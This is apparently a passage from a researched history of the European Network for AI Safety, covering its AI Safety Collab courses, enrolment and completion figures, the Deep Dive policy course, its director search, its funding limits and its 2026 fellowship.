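At its launch, ENAIS offered to support anyone who wanted to build a similar network in another region. The Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) held its online launch event on 28 June 2025, and 64 people attended. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) described the new network as "inspired by the European network" in its invitation, *LANAIS Launch Event*.

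*LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety kick-off* set out a plan that closely resembled ENAIS's. It promised a public map and database, events and support for local organisers, and let members choose how visible they wanted to be. It also described a similar problem of people working in isolation, and added that many efforts in Latin America were underfunded and cut off from the global discussion. Its reasons for a regional network were shared languages and history, rather than the AI Act and Schengen. The founders, who were Latin Americans, credited ENAIS with the idea but did not mention any practical help from it.

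## Courses, new leadership and tight funding, 2025 and 2026

From 2025 onwards, courses took up a growing share of ENAIS's work. The most important was AI Safety Collab, whose central team does most of the administration for the local groups that take part. Gáspár made the case for it in *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)* (gergo, 2025), arguing that organisers could build their own skills and run more ambitious local projects if a central team took over part of their large operational workload. He admitted that he was not on any of the teams that support university and city groups, and that those teams might already have considered the idea and preferred other projects.

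### From a German course to an international one

The best records come from AIS Collab Germany, which ran rounds in winter 2023 and summer 2024 for students and professionals who were new to AI safety. In its report on these rounds, it named ENAIS as a possible partner or funder and proposed expanding abroad with ENAIS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Collab. The German organisers therefore still regarded AI Safety Collab as separate.

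An international programme already existed by then. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses* lists courses that have used the textbook of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). It includes a pilot cohort of AI Safety Collab and another cohort in summer 2024, and credits both to "ENAIS / AI Safety Collab", though its compiler may have applied a later label to earlier rounds.

ENAIS was clearly involved by January 2025, when it co-signed the plans for the next round, *AI Safety Collab 2025* (Evander H., gergo and ENAIS, 2025). In its call for the summer round, published that June, AI Safety Collab described itself as "a project of ENAIS". Nobody seems to have announced a merger, so the two probably combined gradually.

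The spring 2025 round was much larger than the German ones. AIS Collab Germany counted 372 applicants, although the organisers had done little outreach beyond established local groups. They accepted 312 people and assigned 236 to discussion groups, about four times as many as had taken part in Germany the summer before. London had the most participants, with 32, followed by Paris with 15 and Berlin with 12. The course was the European network's biggest project, but people could take it online, and it also had ten participants in Moscow, nine in Bengaluru and eight in New York. According to AI Safety Atlas, participants came from more than 30 countries.

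### How a round works

A local group signs up a few weeks before the course and names an organiser as its contact with the central team. The organiser advertises the course locally and looks for facilitators to lead the weekly discussions. The central team handles applications, scheduling and the shared Slack workspace, trains the facilitators and supplies advertising templates. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025), the call for the first round of 2026, estimated that an organiser would need two to ten hours a week before applications closed and at most three afterwards.

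Participants meet in groups of five to ten, online or in person where enough of them live nearby. In spring 2025, AI Safety Collab hoped that each group would bring enough facilitators for its own members, but a group that could not find enough could borrow from the others. It also asked organisers to talk one-to-one with every engaged participant after the course, and to advertise more if they had the budget. Gáspár's agency Amplify would run their campaigns for free, but groups usually had to pay for the advertisements.

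Both 2025 rounds had eight weeks of discussion and an optional four-week project. Groups could choose a technical track, which used the Atlas, or a policy track, which used BlueDot Impact's materials. The winter 2026 round, from 26 January to 1 March, was shorter, with an orientation week, four weeks of discussion and a single curriculum, Atlas Fundamentals. The call gives no reason for the change. Dropping the project phase probably mattered little, since participants in the German rounds had submitted fewer than five projects in the first round and two in the second.

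### Completion, satisfaction and career plans

AIS Collab Germany published the most detailed figures, but it has not added completions for spring 2025.

| Round | Applicants | Active participants | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | 118 | 63 | 30 |
| Summer 2024 | 83 | 60 | 38 |
| Spring 2025 | 372 | 236 | not published |

In the German rounds, "active" meant having attended at least one session. In spring 2025 it meant only that the organisers had assigned the person to a group, so some of the 236 may never have turned up. In winter 2023, 55 of the 118 applicants attended no sessions, even though nearly all of them had confirmed.

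The report's summary that about half of participants stayed engaged is fair. Across the two German rounds, 68 of 123 active participants (55%) completed the course. But the standard for completion seems to have been fairly lenient. In summer 2024, 63% of active participants counted as having completed the course, even though weekly attendance fell from about 78% to 38% before recovering to 48% at the end.

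The other headline result is that about a quarter of participants planned a long-term career in AI safety. Only about 18 people answered the feedback survey in the winter and about eight in the summer. If the percentages refer to those who answered, a quarter is four or five people in the winter and two in the summer. AIS Collab Germany called the results indicative rather than definitive.

ENAIS was less careful in its advertising. Evander H. and colleagues gave a 63% completion rate and an average satisfaction of 8.9 out of 10 for "recent cohorts", without saying how many people these covered. In the German report, 63% is the completion rate for summer 2024, but 8.9 is the winter 2023 score for "community feeling". When the German organisers asked whether participants would recommend the course to a peer, the averages were about 7.8 and 7. Somebody probably put the two most flattering numbers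 together, although surveys from other cohorts could also have produced an 8.9 for satisfaction. ENAIS repeated both figures in its calls for the spring and summer rounds.

In December 2025, ENAIS and colleagues reported a 54% completion rate and a satisfaction score of 9.5 out of 10, again without denominators. Satisfaction had risen while completion had fallen, which can happen even if the course has not improved. People who dislike a course tend to leave, and those who leave rarely fill in the final survey, so the average score rises when more of the unhappy participants drop out.

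Even high satisfaction would not show that the course changed anyone's career. People who apply for an eight-week course on AI safety are already interested in the subject, and some would have read the same material alone or taken BlueDot's course instead. Stated plans are also weak evidence, because someone who has just spent two months discussing AI risk with a friendly group may sincerely intend to work on it and then take another job.

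The German survey asked what people would have done without the course. About half of the winter respondents and about a quarter of the summer respondents (about two people) said they would not have engaged with AI safety. This is the most useful question on the form, but people are bad at guessing what they would have done. AIS Collab Germany recommended a follow-up survey after three months, which would show whether people had acted on their plans. To estimate the course's effect, ENAIS would also need to follow similar applicants who did not get a place. It had 60 such applicants in spring 2025, although they were presumably weaker on average than those it accepted.

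The German organisers and facilitators together spent nine or ten hours for each person who completed the course, or roughly 340 to 380 hours for the 38 who completed it in summer 2024. That seems reasonable for an introduction to the field, even if only a few participants go on to work in it.

ENAIS's largest claim about AI Safety Collab came in October 2025, when gergo and ENAIS wrote that it had "already reached thousands of participants". This was almost certainly wrong unless they were counting applicants. In 2026, the programme's page for a later course, Better Futures Fellowship, listed 2,361 applicants, more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators over 11 iterations of various courses. In the three rounds with published figures, 63% of applicants became participants. Applying that rate to all 2,361 applicants gives just under 1,500 participants, including people who joined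 after October 2025. More than 1,000 participants is still a lot for such a small team.

### Deep Dive

In June 2025 ENAIS announced Deep Dive, a "201" (second-level) AI policy course for people who had finished an introductory one. Kambar Orazbekov, ENAIS's policy lead, and Rafael, a fellow of the Talos programme in AI policy, had written the curriculum. In *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* (Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS, 2025), they argued that many learners knew the basics but lacked the strategic understanding to deal with international regulation and geopolitics.

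Deep Dive had eight weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading. The first two introduced AI governance and the technical problem of controlling AI systems. Later sessions covered disinformation and cybersecurity, political institutions, warfare, the history of regulation, and how countries differ and might coordinate. Groups could add sessions on law, economics and the arguments against regulating AI. Participants then had three weeks or more to write a policy paper or do another project. Kambar and Rafael had considered using a draft curriculum by Legal Priorities. But it was best suited to lawyers in the United States, and they wanted a more global course.

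Within about two weeks, more than 80 people had expressed interest in taking the course and more than a dozen had applied to facilitate it, according to *Applications Now Open for Deep Dive* (Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS, 2025). The first official cohorts were due to start around 21 July, after a pilot.

A commenter asked which introductory courses would qualify someone for Deep Dive. Lili Csabai, the operations officer of AI Safety Collab, mentioned Collab's policy course, but it did not start until 4 August, too late for participants to finish it before the first Deep Dive cohorts. In a second year, people could have taken the policy course first and then Deep Dive.

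There is little evidence of results. Kambar and colleagues wrote that the pilot had gone well and led to "novel and insightful student papers", but they did not say how many people took part or link to the papers. ENAIS does not appear to have published how many people took or finished the official course.

### The search for a new director

Gáspár left the director's job in 2025 to run EA UK, the national effective altruism organisation. EA UK said when it announced his appointment that he had been a part-time director of ENAIS for the previous two years. He must have started around late 2023, about when ENAIS told Dutch organisers that it had money for part-time salaries. He joined ENAIS's board and helped oversee the search for his successor.

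The new executive director would work remotely for 20 to 25 hours a week at €25 to €40 an hour. The six-month contract was worth about €13,000 to €26,000, and ENAIS would renew it depending on the director's performance and its own funding. At 40 hours a week, the rate would come to €52,000 to €83,000 a year, close to what ENAIS had proposed for a director in France. The rate was reasonable, but the job was insecure. Fundraising was part of it, so a director who failed to raise enough could lose the job for lack of money, perhaps after only one or two grant decisions.

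ENAIS offered the director freedom to set strategy, including whether to keep seeding groups. But the director would report to the board in monthly calls and need its approval for major new programmes and significant expenses. This is normal for a charity and probably useful for a part-time director, since several board members ran organisations of their own. The arrangement was also much clearer than in 2023, when ENAIS promised a board in its launch announcement but did not describe the board's powers.

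Applications closed on 20 October, and ENAIS hoped the director would start in November or early December. It does not seem to have announced a hire. In spring 2026, its EA Forum profile had no post about a new director, and Csabai, Orazbekov and Dennis Howell, who signed its later announcements, had all been on the staff before the search began. A director could have been working without posting, but a new leader who had to raise money would have had good reasons to introduce themselves.

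### Money in 2026

Under the call for the winter 2026 round, Lexley Villasis asked whether facilitators would be paid. ENAIS answered on 1 January that it could not pay them that round because of "funding constraints".

This may not have been a cut. A year earlier, Evander H. and colleagues had asked for "volunteer facilitators", so many or all of the earlier ones had probably also worked for free. Volunteers help a course grow cheaply, and leading a group is a good way to learn the material. But it takes several hours a week, and people who cannot afford to work unpaid are less likely to offer. Volunteers are also freer to leave mid-course.

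The only public clue to a funder is an opportunity listing, *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, which describes the programme as "backed by Lightspeed grants, ensuring reliable funding". An AI wrote the text, and the page includes a request for readers to report inconsistencies. Lightspeed Grants may well have supported the programme at some point, but the claim of reliable funding does not fit what ENAIS told Villasis.

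### The Better Futures Fellowship

ENAIS's main new project in 2026 was a nine-week fellowship on how to make the future good if humanity survives, a topic well beyond introductory AI safety. Lili, Kambar and Dennis (2026) asked for expressions of interest in June, in *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course*. The fellowship draws on a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues at the Forethought Institute. Forethought's staff gave feedback on the curriculum but do not run it.

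To illustrate the essays' argument, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a typical future in which it survives achieves only 10% of the value it could. The expected value is then 8% of what is possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points, whereas making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The second gain is 36 times the first, which is presumably the "36x" that fellows test in their first session. The result depends heavily on the 10% assumption. It also doesn't account for difficulty, and improving the futures in which humanity survives might be much harder than making survival more likely.

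Fellows spend five weeks studying these arguments, the risk that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power, and what a good future would be. Each fellow then has four weeks to produce a piece of research or field-building, which is public by default. Lili and colleagues were looking for people with a background in EA or AI safety who might change direction. They would also count it as a success if a fellow decided, for good reasons, that the work did not suit them.

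The fellowship's start slipped by three weeks, from 10 to 31 August, according to an update from AIS Collab (2026). *Applications Open* (ENAIS, 2026) gave 1 November as the end date. By early December, ENAIS did not seem to have published the number of fellows or their projects. The fellowship is not closely related to the aim of connecting Europe's AI safety community, because it is remote and nothing in the curriculum is specifically European. But its subject fits ENAIS's concern with existential risk, which covers more than extinction. Each group has room for only four to eight people, so the fellowship requires much more work from facilitators for every person it trains.

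### The case for a bigger network

In 2025 a field-builder who planned to work from Zurich argued on LessWrong that Europe needed a much bigger organisation than ENAIS. The proposed organisation would be modelled on the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA groups around the world, and the Good Food Institute, which does the same for groups working on alternatives to meat. It would coordinate national AI safety organisations, start groups in countries that had none, collect resources and distribute money. The Good Food Institute gives its local groups only about $1,000 a year each in basic funding, so the plan need not be expensive.

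The field-builder proposed building this from the bottom up. A local group is an easy way to test whether anyone in a city is interested. If it succeeds, it can grow into a national organisation. A national organisation knows its country's language and politics and can attract more money than volunteers can. Strong national organisations could then jointly form the international one, or one of them could expand abroad. The field-builder liked ENAIS and thought it was doing good work, but guessed that it had stayed small because it lacked funding and because national organisations weren't yet strong enough.

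The first half of this guess fits the record well. ENAIS could not pay its facilitators, offered its director a half-time contract for six months, and repeatedly looked for founders of national groups before it had money for their salaries. But a lack of funding can be a result of staying small as well as a cause. A funder who wanted to know what ENAIS had achieved would have found satisfaction scores without the number of respondents, and very little about what participants did next.

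Good evidence also supports the second half, including the lack of paid organisers that Gáspár had described in Brussels. But weak national organisations did not stop AI Safety Collab from growing, because a group needed only one organiser to join and could send its members to online discussions. Their weakness was a bigger obstacle to work that depended on people in a particular city.

ENAIS's history also supports the idea of growing from a national base. AI Safety Collab's best-documented early rounds were German, and ENAIS drew much of its staff from AI Safety Hungary, where Gáspár, Orazbekov and Csabai all worked. SAIGE, a German AI safety organisation, is a more recent example. The Manifund funding appeal *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day* described plans for a policy conference with about 230 expected attendees, speakers from around Europe and a showcase of SAIGE's own projects.

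ENAIS does not seem to have replied publicly to the proposal. It was already doing some of what the field-builder wanted, including holding monthly calls between organisers and helping new groups. The post had suggested that an international network start under the name of a national organisation. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that it should, because the name would be misleading and might put people off. The field-builder largely agreed, and suggested that a national organisation could lend its contacts and resources to a network with a new name.

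The commenter also thought that Kairos, which had chosen to concentrate on student groups, was the closest thing to a Centre for Effective Altruism for AI safety. Soon afterwards, in July 2025, the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy passed its funding for AI safety university groups to Kairos to distribute, according to a notice listed in *Building the field of AI safety*. ENAIS had named regranting as a possible project in 2023, but there is no public sign that a funder ever gave it money to pass on.
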